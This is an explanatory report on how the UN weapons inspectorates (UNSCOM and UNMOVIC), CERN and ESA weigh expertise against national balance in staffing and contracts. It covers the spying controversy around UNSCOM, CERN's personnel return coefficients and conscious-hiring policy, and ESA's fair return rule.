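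In 1998 the Secretariat asked for 106 new posts to replace gratis personnel (staff lent by governments) in peacekeeping, according to a United Nations meeting record. That was 24 fewer people than governments had been lending in November 1997. About 36 of the posts required officers in active military or police service. The UN would choose and pay these officers, which would help with geographic balance, but they would still return to their own armies or police forces, which control their promotions. The UN can't hire some experts any other way, because their expertise exists only inside governments.

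The practice has not died out entirely. The UN's budget advisers still report on gratis personnel separately from the rest of the staff.

### UNSCOM: lent inspectors in Iraq

The same arrangement had much more serious consequences in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy them, while the IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons. UNSCOM had no regular budget at first. Governments lent it nearly all its staff, at headquarters and in the field, and kept paying them.

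UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by the commission that later replaced UNSCOM, gives a fairly generous account of what UNSCOM achieved with experts paid by governments. UNSCOM had its first team in Iraq within two months. Many countries sent their best experts, especially in the early years, and UNSCOM supervised the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons. It also gathered so much evidence of a secret biological programme that Iraq had to admit to parts of it.

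The arrangement worked less well over time. Governments began to offer less experienced people. An inspector who knew a site was often unavailable for the next visit, so newcomers spent much of their time learning what their predecessors had known. Chief inspectors got three days of training in Bahrain, and the others learned on the job. UNSCOM's chairman also spent a great deal of time asking governments for money and equipment until 1996, when a share of Iraq's oil revenue began to fund the commission.

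Most of the inspectors lent by governments came from the United States, Russia and western Europe, which had the most knowledge of such weapons. Iraq complained that a few states ran the commission and used it to collect intelligence, and for a time it banned American inspectors. Some of the complaint turned out to be true, although Iraq also had an obvious motive to make it, since it was hiding weapons programmes from the inspectors.

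In January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for air strikes the month before. The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the US government then confirmed installing equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept coded radio messages. The government also confirmed passing the parts about banned weapons to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and keeping the rest. US officials blamed Iraq for the overlap, because the same security services guarded both the weapons and the regime.

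Butler flatly denied that UNSCOM had spied or helped others spy, according to RFE/RL's *Iraq* (1999). The newspapers had relied on people around UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, who reportedly said he was convinced of the charges. Annan rejected that description, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM* (1999).

In March the Washington Post described a separate operation that UNSCOM had known nothing about. According to the Post's report, as summarized in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, American technicians installed equipment in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. They hid antennas in it to intercept communications between Iraqi commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task. The account rests on unnamed US officials. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors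 Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman would not discuss whether the United States had kept the operation from UNSCOM, but said that everything the United States did was to support the commission.

The culprits in the March story were technicians with borrowed equipment, so putting every inspector on a UN contract would not have stopped them. UNSCOM would also have needed to own its cameras and transmitters, or at least to employ people who could take them apart.

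Iraq stopped the inspections in August 1998, and the inspectors left the country that December, just before the air strikes. The spying reports came afterward and made it very hard for the Security Council to send the same organization back.

### UNMOVIC: inspectors on UN contracts

In March 1999 a panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended that the UN employ its inspectors directly wherever possible instead of borrowing them from governments. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so the recommendation came partly from people who had worked under the old arrangement. That December, Security Council Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The resolution called for qualified and experienced staff from "the broadest possible geographical base". They were to be international civil servants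 under Article 100 of the UN Charter, taking no instructions from any government.

Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat who had led the IAEA, became UNMOVIC's chairman and wrote its organizational plan, which the United Nations (2000) published in April 2000. Under the plan, the UN would pay the staff, and Blix would accept experts paid by their governments only in special circumstances and approve each one personally. UNSCOM's staff could apply for the new jobs but had no right to them, and about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left. UNMOVIC kept around a third of UNSCOM's experienced staff.

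UNMOVIC could not afford to keep hundreds of specialists waiting in New York, so it had a small permanent staff and a roster of outside experts from more than 50 countries. Everyone on the roster took UNMOVIC's training course first. When Blix called them up, they became UN employees on short contracts. This compromise gave UNMOVIC rare skills at short notice without governments paying the experts during the mission, but those with government jobs at home would still return to them afterwards.

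Governments also lost their formal say in who was hired. In October 2002 a British minister told Parliament that UNMOVIC did not have to inform the British government when it hired a Briton (Hansard, 2002). The minister knew of seven Britons working there full time.

The two commissions differed in several ways that affected both skill and trust:

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid the staff | Mostly their own governments | The UN |
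| Start of inspections | Within two months | Almost three years after its creation, because Iraq refused entry |
| Training | Three days for chief inspectors, none for others | Several weeks for everyone |
| Equipment | Mostly from member states | Mostly its own |
| Nationality | Expertise first, a wide spread where possible | More weight on a wide spread, with expertise still important |

When inspections resumed in November 2002, UNMOVIC had about 270 inspectors from 48 countries, but nearly a third reportedly came from four major powers. UNMOVIC would not confirm the inspectors' nationalities, though The Christian Science Monitor's *Inexperience marks team of inspectors* cited reports of 27 Americans, 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 Britons. The Arab League complained that the team had at most three Arabs, although it was going to an Arab country.

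### How good and how independent UNMOVIC was

Former UNSCOM inspectors worried about the inexperience of the new inspectors, three quarters of whom had never been to Iraq. Tim McCarthy, who had taken part in 15 inspections there, told The Christian Science Monitor that it had taken five or six visits to grasp the scale of Iraq's programmes. He thought inexperience might make the new teams too cautious. Jonathan Tucker, a former bioweapons inspector, pointed out that the signs of illicit production could be very subtle.

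UNMOVIC's review partly supports them. UNMOVIC planned to rotate staff between inspecting sites and analysing the results, but both jobs needed experienced people and there weren't enough, so the two divisions competed for them. UNMOVIC also acknowledged in the review that very few states have people who have mass-produced chemical or biological weapons, and no geographic balance rule can increase that number.

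UNMOVIC's results were good. It carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in 111 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, an assessment by the verification specialist Trevor Findlay. It found no hidden chemical or biological weapons programmes and refuted American claims about mobile biological laboratories. It also found missiles that could fly further than the permitted 150 km, and was destroying them when the US-led invasion forced it to leave in March 2003. The American-led team that searched Iraq afterwards had more than six times as long and much freer access, but did not overturn UNMOVIC's conclusions.

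UNMOVIC's record is better evidence of its independence than of its skill. It had dozens of Americans and Britons on its teams, yet it reached the opposite conclusions to those that Washington and London were pressing hard for. An inspectorate under American control is unlikely to have done that. UNMOVIC's skill is harder to judge. Critics feared that novices would miss well-hidden weapons, but there were none, and Iraq had very little else left to find. UNSCOM had faced a harder test in the 1990s, when its borrowed experts uncovered a biological programme that Iraq was concealing. UNMOVIC also had better detectors than UNSCOM, and Iraq, facing invasion, never kept it out of a site.

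A UN contract means that a government can't legally instruct an inspector or stop their pay, but it doesn't prevent an intelligence service from recruiting one. According to *Arms inspectors in Iraq* (Ferguson, 2002), Blix said in 2002 that there might be spies on the team and promised to send away any who were discovered. UNMOVIC also protected itself with a rule that governments could give it intelligence but would get none back.

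A contract doesn't change how people think, either. Tucker recalled that UNSCOM's French and Russian inspectors tended to give Iraq the benefit of the doubt, while the Americans and British were much more sceptical. They had learned their trade in different governments, so nobody needed to instruct them. Mixing nationalities on a team probably does more to balance these views than changing the employer. UNMOVIC argued in its review that people from countries without weapons expertise brought other skills and viewpoints that could temper a judgement, and that Iraq found it harder to accuse a mixed team of a hidden agenda. UNMOVIC was assessing its own policy, but the second point is plausible because Iraq's complaints about UNSCOM had always centred on a few countries.

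States can also use a wide geographical base as an excuse to weaken an inspectorate. A state that wants an inspection to fail can insist on inspectors who don't know what to look for instead of opposing the inspection openly. While Blix was recruiting, some Security Council members who wanted to placate Iraq pressed to keep experienced arms control professionals out of UNMOVIC, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Blix resisted the pressure.

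UNMOVIC had nearly three years to prepare only because Iraq would not let it in. UNSCOM had to start at once and could hardly have done so without borrowing staff from governments. The General Assembly's 1997 exception for urgent new mandates suits such cases. It allows governments to lend staff until the members agree to pay for permanent ones. Many of UNSCOM's inspectors and backers had expected the job to take about a year, but it was still relying on lent staff when the Security Council replaced it after more than eight years.

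## CERN: comparing each country's staff with its budget share

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border, finds experts easily, unlike the weapons inspectorates. In its personnel statistics, CERN (2020) reported that it received 14,046 applications for staff jobs in 2019 and selected 116 people. But few applicants come from the countries that pay most. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has about 6% of the staff, while France pays less and has more than a third.

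These figures cover only CERN's staff members, who numbered 2,660 in 2019 and were mostly engineers and technicians. CERN also employed 770 fellows, mainly recent graduates on temporary contracts. Most of the physicists who work on its experiments are "users", visiting researchers whose home institutes employ them. The 12,428 users in 2019 included 1,208 Germans and 774 French, so German science benefits more from CERN than the staff figures suggest.

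### Competence first, then a fair distribution

CERN's Staff Rules rank competence above geography, as the UN Charter does. Rule S II 1.03 requires the Director-General to take steps to appoint people "of the highest competence and integrity" who are fit for the job. Rule S II 1.04 adds a duty to seek "as fair a distribution as possible" among the nationalities of full and associate members, and between men and women. This duty is expressly subject to the first rule, as the full text in Evrard (2025), *Careers and attractiveness / retention of talent at CERN*, shows.

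Like the Charter, the two rules don't specify whether candidates must meet a minimum standard of competence or be ranked by it, and they don't define a fair distribution of jobs among countries. In practice, member states judge their share of jobs against what they pay. *Diversity Management, when policies meet practices* (Duret, 2018), a thesis written during an internship at CERN, found that nationality differs from other kinds of diversity there because governments see jobs partly as a return on their investment.

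People from non-member countries aren't eligible for most CERN staff jobs. CERN's *Recruitment Policy* makes an exception for a few posts in experimental and theoretical physics. The Director-General can also authorize an outside appointment when a job needs a rare skill that nobody in the member states seems to have. CERN selected three of the 2,275 people from non-member countries who applied in 2019.

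Associate Member States, such as India, Pakistan and Ukraine, take part on more limited terms than full members. Their nationals can apply for staff jobs, but each state's share of the budget limits how many CERN may appoint. CERN does not impose this nationality quota on full members, which allows France to have far more staff than its payments would justify.

The limit seems to matter only for associates that pay very little. India paid 1.18% of the budget in 2019, equivalent to about 31 posts, but had only three nationals on the staff. CERN chose one of the 1,185 Indians who applied that year, and the limit can't explain why CERN didn't choose more. Pakistan's payments were equivalent to about four posts, and 402 Pakistanis applied. By 2024 Pakistan and Ukraine both had a slightly larger share of the staff than of the budget, so CERN may not apply the limit rigidly. One or two people are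 enough to take such a small contributor over the limit.

### The personnel return coefficient

CERN measures the balance among its members with a personnel return coefficient, a country's share of the staff divided by its share of the budget. For Germany, that is about 6% ÷ 20%, or 0.30. The 2024 coefficients below come from Evrard (2025), in *Does the five-yearly review at CERN guarantee the laboratory's attractiveness?*, a seminar given on behalf of CERN's Staff Association. The 2019 figures show what the coefficients mean in people:

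| Country | Staff in 2019 | Staff at exact balance in 2019 | Coefficient in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 174 | 536 | 0.30 |
| Netherlands | 65 | 118 | 0.48 |
| United Kingdom | 217 | 418 | 0.49 |
| Italy | 313 | 269 | 1.28 |
| Switzerland | 224 | 107 | 2.08 |
| France | 977 | 364 | 2.72 |

In 2019 France had about 613 more staff than its payments would justify, while Germany and the United Kingdom together had about 563 fewer.

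The coefficient bases a country's expected share of staff only on its budget contribution, as the UN's ranges did until 1962. But CERN tolerates much more imbalance than the UN. The UN's range begins 15% below a country's midpoint, which would correspond to a coefficient of 0.85. Evrard's yearly counts of underrepresented states at CERN fit a threshold of about 0.5. Hungary (0.67) and Finland (0.76) would be underrepresented by the UN's standard but not by CERN's.

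The imbalance has grown over the past two decades. Evrard tracks eight countries, most of them underrepresented among CERN's staff: Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Czechia and Slovakia. Their combined share of the staff fell from 27% in 2002 to 19% in 2024.

Recruitment explains much of this fall. Among staff in 2019, Germans made up 9% of those recruited before 2007 but 4.5% of those recruited since. The Dutch share dropped from 4.4% to 0.9%, while the French share rose from 33% to 40%. As the older group retires, the German and Dutch shares will keep falling unless CERN recruits more people from both countries than it did from 2007 to 2019.

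### Too few applicants

A country could be underrepresented on CERN's staff because few of its people apply, because CERN rejects them, or because they soon leave. Early departures don't seem to be the cause. Six of the 174 Germans left in 2019, a slightly lower rate than for the staff as a whole, and fewer than 2% of CERN's staff resign each year, according to Evrard.

CERN's figures for staff jobs in 2019 show that the gap appears before anyone is selected. The bottom group in this table consists of the eight states that CERN later listed as "poorly balanced", its term for underrepresented members:

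| | Share of budget | Share of applicants | Share of those selected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.2% | 1.6% | 3.4% | 1.75% |
| United Kingdom | 15.7% | 4.4% | 7.8% | 1.45% |
| France | 13.7% | 19.7% | 27.6% | 1.15% |
| Switzerland | 4.0% | 9.3% | 5.2% | 0.46% |
| Eight poorly balanced states | 49.7% | 8.8% | 20.7% | 1.94% |

The eight states paid half the budget and supplied under a tenth of the applicants but a fifth of the people selected, so selection reduced the imbalance. CERN selected only four Germans that year, too few to prove much, but the combined figures for all eight states are stronger evidence. CERN selected 24 of their 1,238 applicants, and would have selected 12 at the success rate of the eight states it later listed as overrepresented.

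Nearly all of this advantage arose before the interviews. CERN invited 6.4% of applicants from the poorly balanced states to a selection board, compared with 3.6% of those from the overrepresented states. Once invited, the two groups had similar chances of being selected, 30% and 27%. Managers may have favoured scarce nationalities when they drew up their lists. But applicants willing to move from Copenhagen or Hamburg may also be better candidates on average than those who apply because they live nearby, and they may apply for different jobs.

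Fellowships have the same shortage of German applicants, who made up 3.1% of the total in 2019. Germans who applied did about as well as other applicants, excluding Pakistanis and Indians. CERN selected 13.8% of the Germans and 13.3% of all applicants outside those two nationalities. Including Pakistanis and Indians lowers the overall rate to 8.3%, because they made up 39% of applicants and received only six of the 247 fellowships. French applicants did better, at 20%.

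Fellowships affect the national balance of CERN's staff because many fellows later join the staff. Of the 112 people who joined the staff in 2019, 36 had been fellows and another 12 already had some other status at CERN. The number of Germans selected for fellowships fell from 49 in 2016 to 13 in 2019, which probably left fewer German fellows to join the staff in the following years.

At their 2019 success rate, about 1,330 Germans would have had to apply for staff jobs to win a fifth of the places, but only 228 applied.

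### Location, pay and language

The local labour market explains most of the French surplus. In 2019 French nationals held 60% of CERN's technical jobs and 53% of its office jobs, but only 18% of its scientific and engineering jobs. Two thirds of the French staff were local residents or did not receive the allowance for people recruited from abroad, compared with only six of the 174 Germans. CERN treats its most junior jobs as local. Evrard explains that it sets pay for the lowest three of its ten grades by comparison with employers in the region.

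Duret recommended advertising technical and manual jobs more widely in other member states. That might help a little, but an electrician in Leipzig has much less reason to move to Geneva than a physicist does.

The imbalance looks much smaller if only physicists, engineers and professional administrators are counted. On that basis, the French coefficient in 2019 was about 1.4 instead of 2.7, and the German one was 0.50 instead of 0.32. The UN's desirable ranges leave out clerical staff, and a similar rule at CERN would reduce the measured imbalance without changing the staff. Germany would still have only half the professional staff that its payments would justify.

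Germany's remaining shortage is mostly of engineers. Germans held only 10% of CERN's scientific and engineering jobs, which make up nearly half the staff. CERN employed 83 research physicists in 2019, and 18 of them were German, a slightly higher proportion than Germany's share of the budget. Only seven were French, so France was underrepresented in the laboratory's core subject. Germans also made up 20% of the doctoral students CERN selected between 2015 and 2019, almost exactly their country's budget share, although special German funding may account for some of that.

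The most likely reason is that engineers have more alternatives. A particle physicist who wants to work on the largest collider has to work with CERN, while an engineer who designs magnets or control systems can find a good job in German industry. CERN says it recruits mainly from the private sector, so it competes directly with those employers.

Pay is part of that competition. The Staff Association argues that attractive salaries and benefits are the best way to recruit from underrepresented countries. It points to CERN's five-yearly salary surveys, which found that Swiss high-tech companies paid 41% more than CERN in the 2010 review, 31% more in 2015 and 9% more in 2021. The Association exists partly to win better pay, and the surveys give its view only limited support. The gap shrank over that period, yet the share of staff from the eight countries that Evrard tracks kept falling. Swiss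 pay is also the wrong comparison for candidates in cities such as Munich or Manchester, who would weigh CERN's offer against salaries at home.

Comparing countries gives the pay argument more support. Greece and Portugal, where engineers earn much less, had coefficients of 2.61 and 2.25 in 2024, while Norway, Denmark and Sweden were all below 0.4. But Czechia had only 0.45 and Slovenia 0.20, although wages in both are well below Scandinavian levels. Austria's coefficient of 0.99 is the hardest to explain, because Austria shares Germany's language and has similar wages. Austrians were also about 10% of CERN's new doctoral students between 2015 and 2019, while Austria paid 2% of the budget, so close ties between its universities and CERN may have raised its coefficient.

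A lack of job security may also put people off, particularly those who already have permanent jobs. In 2019, 56 staff left CERN because their contracts had expired, while 52 moved from a limited contract to an indefinite one. In a survey reported by Evrard, nationals of underrepresented countries wanted indefinite contracts sooner, and some asked whether it made sense to apply for a temporary post after 35. Respondents also wanted more help with housing and worried that very specialized work would make it hard to return to industry. Pay appeared among both CERN's attractions and the things to improve. Evrard doesn't say how many people gave each answer, so it isn't clear from the survey which problem matters most.

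Language was a barrier until recently, because vacancy notices asked for proficiency in both English and French. This favoured French, Swiss and Belgian applicants and probably discouraged many Danes and Dutch people, who usually speak English well but French less often. The requirement can't have been decisive, though, because Greece and Poland were overrepresented and few of their people grow up speaking French.

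### From 25 by '25 to conscious hiring

CERN began its 25 by '25 initiative in 2021. *25 by ’25 initiative* (Hattersley, 2025) describes two goals for the end of 2025, which were to raise the share of women among staff and fellows to 25% and to reduce "nationality clusters", meaning departments or groups in which one nationality exceeds 25%. Each department chose its own measures. The most common were part-time diversity officers, exit surveys, and dashboards that showed the gender and nationality of applicants.

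The share of women rose from 21% to 24.7%. Hattersley also reports greater diversity of nationality and fewer, smaller clusters at group level, but gives no figures. Eliminating the clusters by 2025 was never realistic. If no nationality exceeded 25% of any department, none could exceed 25% of the whole staff, so the number of French staff would have had to fall from 977 to about 665. Forty-eight French staff left in 2019, and at that rate the reduction would have taken more than six years even if CERN had stopped hiring French people. Meeting the goal might not have helped Germany, because a department could have replaced its French staff with Italians.

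Member states with too few staff at CERN for their budget share then put more pressure on the organization. In April 2024 the Director-General, Fabiola Gianotti, said that several of them had openly linked their support for CERN's future to jobs, and that their backing for the Future Circular Collider, the proposed successor to CERN's present collider, "might be contingent upon an improvement in their personnel returns". *Conscious hiring at CERN* (Purvis, 2024) quotes the statement as a reason for a new hiring policy. The threat was credible because Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Denmark together pay almost half the budget.

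The policy that followed, "conscious hiring", makes managers consider nationality at nearly every step. It relies on two lists, which in September 2024 named Czechia, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom as poorly balanced, and Belgium, Bulgaria, France, Greece, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland as overrepresented. Some members, including Spain and Austria, were on neither list. The lists are fairly crude, since they group Poland, which had a coefficient of 1.18 in 2023, with France, which had 2.71.

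Purvis describes how the department responsible for CERN's sites and civil engineering planned to apply the policy. Before advertising posts, managers identify those that require local knowledge, such as familiarity with local legislation, or both languages from the first day. Directors must approve this list, and the posts on it are exempt from all the measures.

For other posts, the vacancy notice no longer requires both English and French on arrival. Bello, writing for the management in *Strengthening our diverse workforce while upholding excellence*, explains that recruits instead commit to improving in both languages, with some support from CERN. The personnel department also searches for candidates directly. It is supposed to report on applicants' nationalities before the deadline, so that the deadline can be extended or the post advertised again if too few applicants come from the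 poorly balanced states.

Managers then draw up a long list and a short list. They must identify the most suitable woman, the most suitable man and the most suitable candidate from a poorly balanced state, or explain in writing why there is none. At most half of the people invited to the selection board for a staff job may come from overrepresented states. The head of department must approve any list that isn't diverse enough.

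At the end of the process, the head of the department that Purvis describes must also authorize the hiring of anyone from an overrepresented state. For professional jobs, Bello says the Director-General must approve selections from overrepresented "clusters". The rules for graduates (the successors to fellows) and students go further in requiring managers to justify their choice in writing if the preferred candidate is neither a woman nor from a poorly balanced state.

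Bello says the policy involves no quotas and no positive or negative discrimination. He is right about quotas, since no full member faces a ceiling on its posts, but the claim about discrimination is doubtful. A manager who wants to hire an Italian may need a signature that they wouldn't need for an equally good Dane, and busy managers are likely to avoid the extra step when they can.

The limit on interviews is probably the strongest part of the policy. CERN's rule can remove a candidate as well as add one, whereas the European Commission's interview rule can only add one. In 2019, before the limit existed, 251 of the 430 people invited to selection boards (58%) came from the eight states that are now on the overrepresented list. To reduce that share to half, CERN could have replaced 36 of them with candidates from other states or invited another 72 people from those states. The second option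 would have taken more time but excluded nobody. The effect on individual posts would have varied widely, because some boards must have seen almost nobody from outside the overrepresented states.

The policy will probably do little about most of the French surplus. The Director-General's approval applies to professional jobs, where the surplus is smallest. Many of the technical and office jobs that French people hold could qualify for the local-knowledge exemption.

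### Objections and early results

In its slides, the department warned of further delays, the loss of good candidates and tokenism, where managers might interview someone only to satisfy the rule. It also asked what would happen if there weren't enough suitable applicants from the right countries. This is a serious problem for a policy that mostly takes effect after people have applied. In 2019 there were on average only two German applicants for each person selected, across jobs as different as accounting and cryogenics.

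The slides also urged departments to be honest about which posts were "really open competition", with no internal candidate in mind, and to concentrate on those. If a manager has already chosen a colleague, interviewing a Norwegian applicant won't change the outcome and will waste the applicant's time. Such cases may be common, since more than 40% of staff recruits in 2019 already had some status at CERN. For those jobs, the balance of nationalities depends more on whom CERN earlier chose as fellows than on whom it interviews.

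The Staff Association accepts that the imbalance is a problem and says it raised the matter with member states in 2020. It opposes quotas and what it calls the "bashing" of any member state, and it wants excellence to remain the main criterion. It also points out that more applications from underrepresented countries won't necessarily lead to more staff. That is true of any single competition, but the 2019 figures suggest that more applications would help considerably, because applicants from these countries already succeeded at above-average rates.

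Applications seem to be rising. Bello reports a significant increase from Germany, Israel, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, which management attributes to outreach and a new recruitment campaign. The European Commission's outreach was much less successful. However, Bello gives no numbers, and even if German applications doubled from their 2019 level, they would be about a third of what Germany would need to get a fifth of the places.

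The coefficients had barely changed by the end of 2024, when the policy was only a few months old. Compared with 2023, Czechia's rose from 0.33 to 0.45, Norway's from 0.25 to 0.30 and the United Kingdom's from 0.47 to 0.49. The coefficients for Germany and the Netherlands stayed the same, and those for Denmark and Sweden fell slightly. Seven of the eight overrepresented states, including France and Switzerland, also had slightly higher coefficients. The combined staff share of the countries that Evrard tracks rose from 18.6% to 19.2%, an increase of fewer than 20 people. In September 2025, Evrard said that neither initiative had yet produced conclusive results.

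Because turnover is low, even a very successful policy would change the coefficients slowly. In 2019, 112 people joined the staff, four of them German, and six Germans left. If a fifth of the recruits had been German, about 23 would have joined, and the number of Germans would have grown by 17. That would have raised Germany's coefficient by about 0.03. At that pace, going from 0.3 to 0.6 would take roughly ten years.

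## The European Space Agency: fair return in contracts and in staff

ESA's members also compare what they get back with what they pay, but they look mostly at contracts, while CERN's members look at jobs. ESA had a budget of €7.68 billion and around 3,000 staff in 2025, according to the online overview it keeps up to date (ESA, 2000). Even if each employee cost €200,000 a year, staff would take up less than a tenth of the budget. Far more money goes to the companies that build satellites, rockets and instruments.

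The ESA Convention, the agency's founding treaty of 1975, has separate rules for staff and contracts. The staff clause, in *Article XII* on the website of the Japanese space agency, JAXA, requires ESA to recruit people on their qualifications, "taking into account an adequate distribution of posts" among members' nationals, but doesn't define "adequate". The article on contracts, in ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution*, requires ESA to let all members take part equitably, taking into account what they pay. It also calls for competitive bidding, "except where this should be incompatible with other defined objectives". The Convention therefore puts merit first in recruitment but allows fair return to take priority over competition in awarding contracts.

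### How ESA calculates a country's return

ESA calculates a country's return coefficient by dividing its share of contracts by its share of contributions. *Annex V* of the ESA Convention, reproduced by JAXA, requires ESA to weight contracts by their "technological interest", so some count for less than their full value. The weighting reflects how much more a company learns from developing a new instrument than from constructing a building. The Council, where each member state has one vote, sets the weights.

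Suppose a country pays 10% of the contributions, and its companies win €100 million of the €1,000 million that ESA awards. Without weights, its coefficient would be 1. But if €60 million of its work is on instruments, which count in full, and €40 million is on buildings, which count at a quarter of their value (these weights are invented), its weighted total is €70 million. If all of ESA's contracts have a weighted value of €900 million, the country's share is 7.8% and its coefficient is 0.78.

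That would be below the minimum. The annex set the minimum at 0.8 for the first three years and let the Council raise it later, but never set it below 0.8. Ministers adopted a new rule in 1997, and ESA's guidance for bidders uses 0.98 to illustrate the ratio a country must reach by the end of a period. The country in the example would need another €2 million of full-weight work to reach 0.8, but about €18 million to reach 0.98.

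ESA calculates the coefficients every quarter and reviews them formally every three years. If a country is below the floor at a review, the Director General must propose ways to correct this within a year under the normal contract rules. If that fails, the Director General must propose measures that override those rules. Neither the UN's desirable ranges nor CERN's staff policy has as strong a remedy.

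Most of the balancing happens before ESA awards a contract. ESA also sets minimum returns for categories of programmes, and it expects bidders to form teams of companies whose nationalities match what each country has paid in. A German company that needs batteries for a satellite may choose a Portuguese supplier over a better Danish one because Portugal helped to fund the programme and Denmark did not. ESA counts the nationality of the company, which it judges by where the company has its registered office, management and research centres and where it will do the work.

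Actual coefficients seem to be close to 1. The British figure was 0.99 at the end of 2024, according to the UK Space Agency. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* puts the return at 0.9 to 0.95 for all members over five years, but this can't be the Convention's coefficient. Shares of contracts and shares of contributions both add up to 100%, so if some countries are below 1, others must be above it. The lower figures may be minimums, or they may measure the money returned after ESA has paid its own costs.

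### What fair return costs

Critics object that fair return makes ESA buy from countries that are owed contracts, even when the best suppliers are elsewhere. The best-known critic is Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness urged the EU to press for the rule's gradual removal. Draghi argued that the rule split supply chains artificially, duplicated capacity in small markets and made it hard to replace a supplier that performed badly. Delays to Ariane 6, Europe's newest large rocket, had already made the rule less popular.

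The evidence for these drawbacks is mostly indirect. ESA takes about 33 weeks to process a contract and NASA takes 18, according to *Building a European competitive edge in space* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CEPS. Some of the extra time is probably spent balancing nationalities, but CEPS gives no breakdown. CEPS also reports that Europe's share of the world market for building and launching spacecraft fell from 21% in 2008 to 10% in 2023. Fair return can't explain that fall by itself, because the rule was already in force when Europe was doing well. The United States also spends nearly five times as much public money on space as Europe does.

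However, the rule may do more harm now than in 2008. CEPS attributes the fall in launch costs to reusable rockets, standard components and companies that make most of their parts themselves. Fair return works against such in-house production, since a company that made everything in one country would leave the other funding countries without contracts.

Dropping the rule wouldn't guarantee competition. The European Union doesn't apply fair return to its own space programmes, but it still ended up with a single consortium when it bought IRIS², a planned network of communications satellites. ESPI's *The Draghi Report* (2024) blames the limited competition and direct pressure from governments for delays and higher prices. ESPI, a research institute that ESA helped to found, isn't neutral, but IRIS² is a reasonable example of governments fighting over contracts when no formula divides them.

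### Whether states pay more because of it

Supporters say governments pay more when they know the money will return to their own companies as contracts. This matters especially at ESA because many of its programmes are optional, and each member decides which ones to join and how much to pay. In its position paper *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, Eurospace, the European space industry's trade association, finds it hard to imagine what could replace this funding. Its members receive the contracts, so they have an interest in keeping the rule. But Eurospace also admits that fair return fragments the industry and requires a large control mechanism.

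Spain, for example, doubled its contribution at ESA's ministerial meeting in November 2025, and its minister tied the money directly to benefits for Spanish industry, according to Alta Grove's *Launchers secure comms LEO PNT Spain doubles its ESA investment*. Members together promised €22.3 billion, 31% more than in 2022, according to ESA's Director General (Aschbacher, 2025, *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting*).

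Fair return can't explain the increase, because it applied in 2022 too. Security concerns probably contributed more. The rule may still explain why the total is so high, but testing that would require some members to fund an optional programme without any promise of contracts.

Fair return doesn't cover the money ESA receives from the EU, which was about €2.0 billion of ESA's €7.2 billion budget in 2022, according to ESPI. European governments therefore fund some space work without a guaranteed return. This is the nearest comparison for how they would behave at ESA without fair return, but it is weak evidence because they have to pay into the EU budget, while they can leave an optional ESA programme.

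### The reforms

ESA has tried to loosen the fair return rule without abandoning it. In June 2024 its Council agreed to what officials called a "first step" towards more flexibility, SpaceNews reported. Aschbacher suggested that ESA would hold a competition, choose the winner and only then ask governments for money. That December a group of officials, government representatives and industry representatives recommended broader programmes and fewer separate accounts for tracking returns. Aschbacher said at the time that ESA would not drop fair return.

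ESA planned to try a change called "fair contribution" in its European Launcher Challenge, a competition for new rocket companies. Suppose three countries promise €40 million, €35 million and €25 million for a €100 million programme. Ordinary fair return would require the winning company to divide the work among them in about the same proportions. Under fair contribution, the company picks its suppliers first. If the best suppliers would do €55 million of the work in the first country, €35 million in the second and €10 million in the third, ESA asks the countries to change their contributions to match.

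This lets companies choose the best suppliers, but the first country now has to provide another €15 million. If it refuses, the company must change its team or ESA must find the money elsewhere. De Selding reports in *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* that some industry officials doubted that governments would accept the arrangement, and that ESA expected to rework the list of subcontractors if necessary.

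The reform was still incomplete in 2026. Aschbacher wrote in December 2025 that ESA "will" update its fair return rules, and in March 2026 CEPS was still recommending a gradual move to choosing suppliers on merit. Besides fair contribution, CEPS suggested letting governments move money between related programmes, or balancing returns over a whole field, so that a country with too few contracts for one navigation satellite could make up for it on the next. At a meeting that September, ESA and industry leaders debated how to balance competition against industrial scale, and agreed that ESA's processes should be faster (ESA, 2026).

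Mergers may force further changes. Airbus, Thales and Leonardo plan to combine their satellite businesses, and Aschbacher has said that ESA will take this into account in its industrial policy (Agence Europe, *According to Josef Aschbacher, merger of satellite divisions*). One large company with factories in several countries could move work between them to satisfy the fair return rule. But ESA would have fewer bidders, and it would find it harder to resist the demands of a supplier that so many governments wanted to protect.

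### Who can work at ESA

By April 2026, nationals of 28 countries could apply for ESA staff jobs, according to the agency's vacancy notice *Senior Talent Management Expert* (2026). People from Bulgaria, Croatia and Malta, which have looser ties to ESA, can apply only for graduate traineeships and research fellowships, according to the agency's *Who are we looking for?* page. Cypriots used to face the same restriction but became eligible for staff jobs as their country's ties with ESA grew closer.

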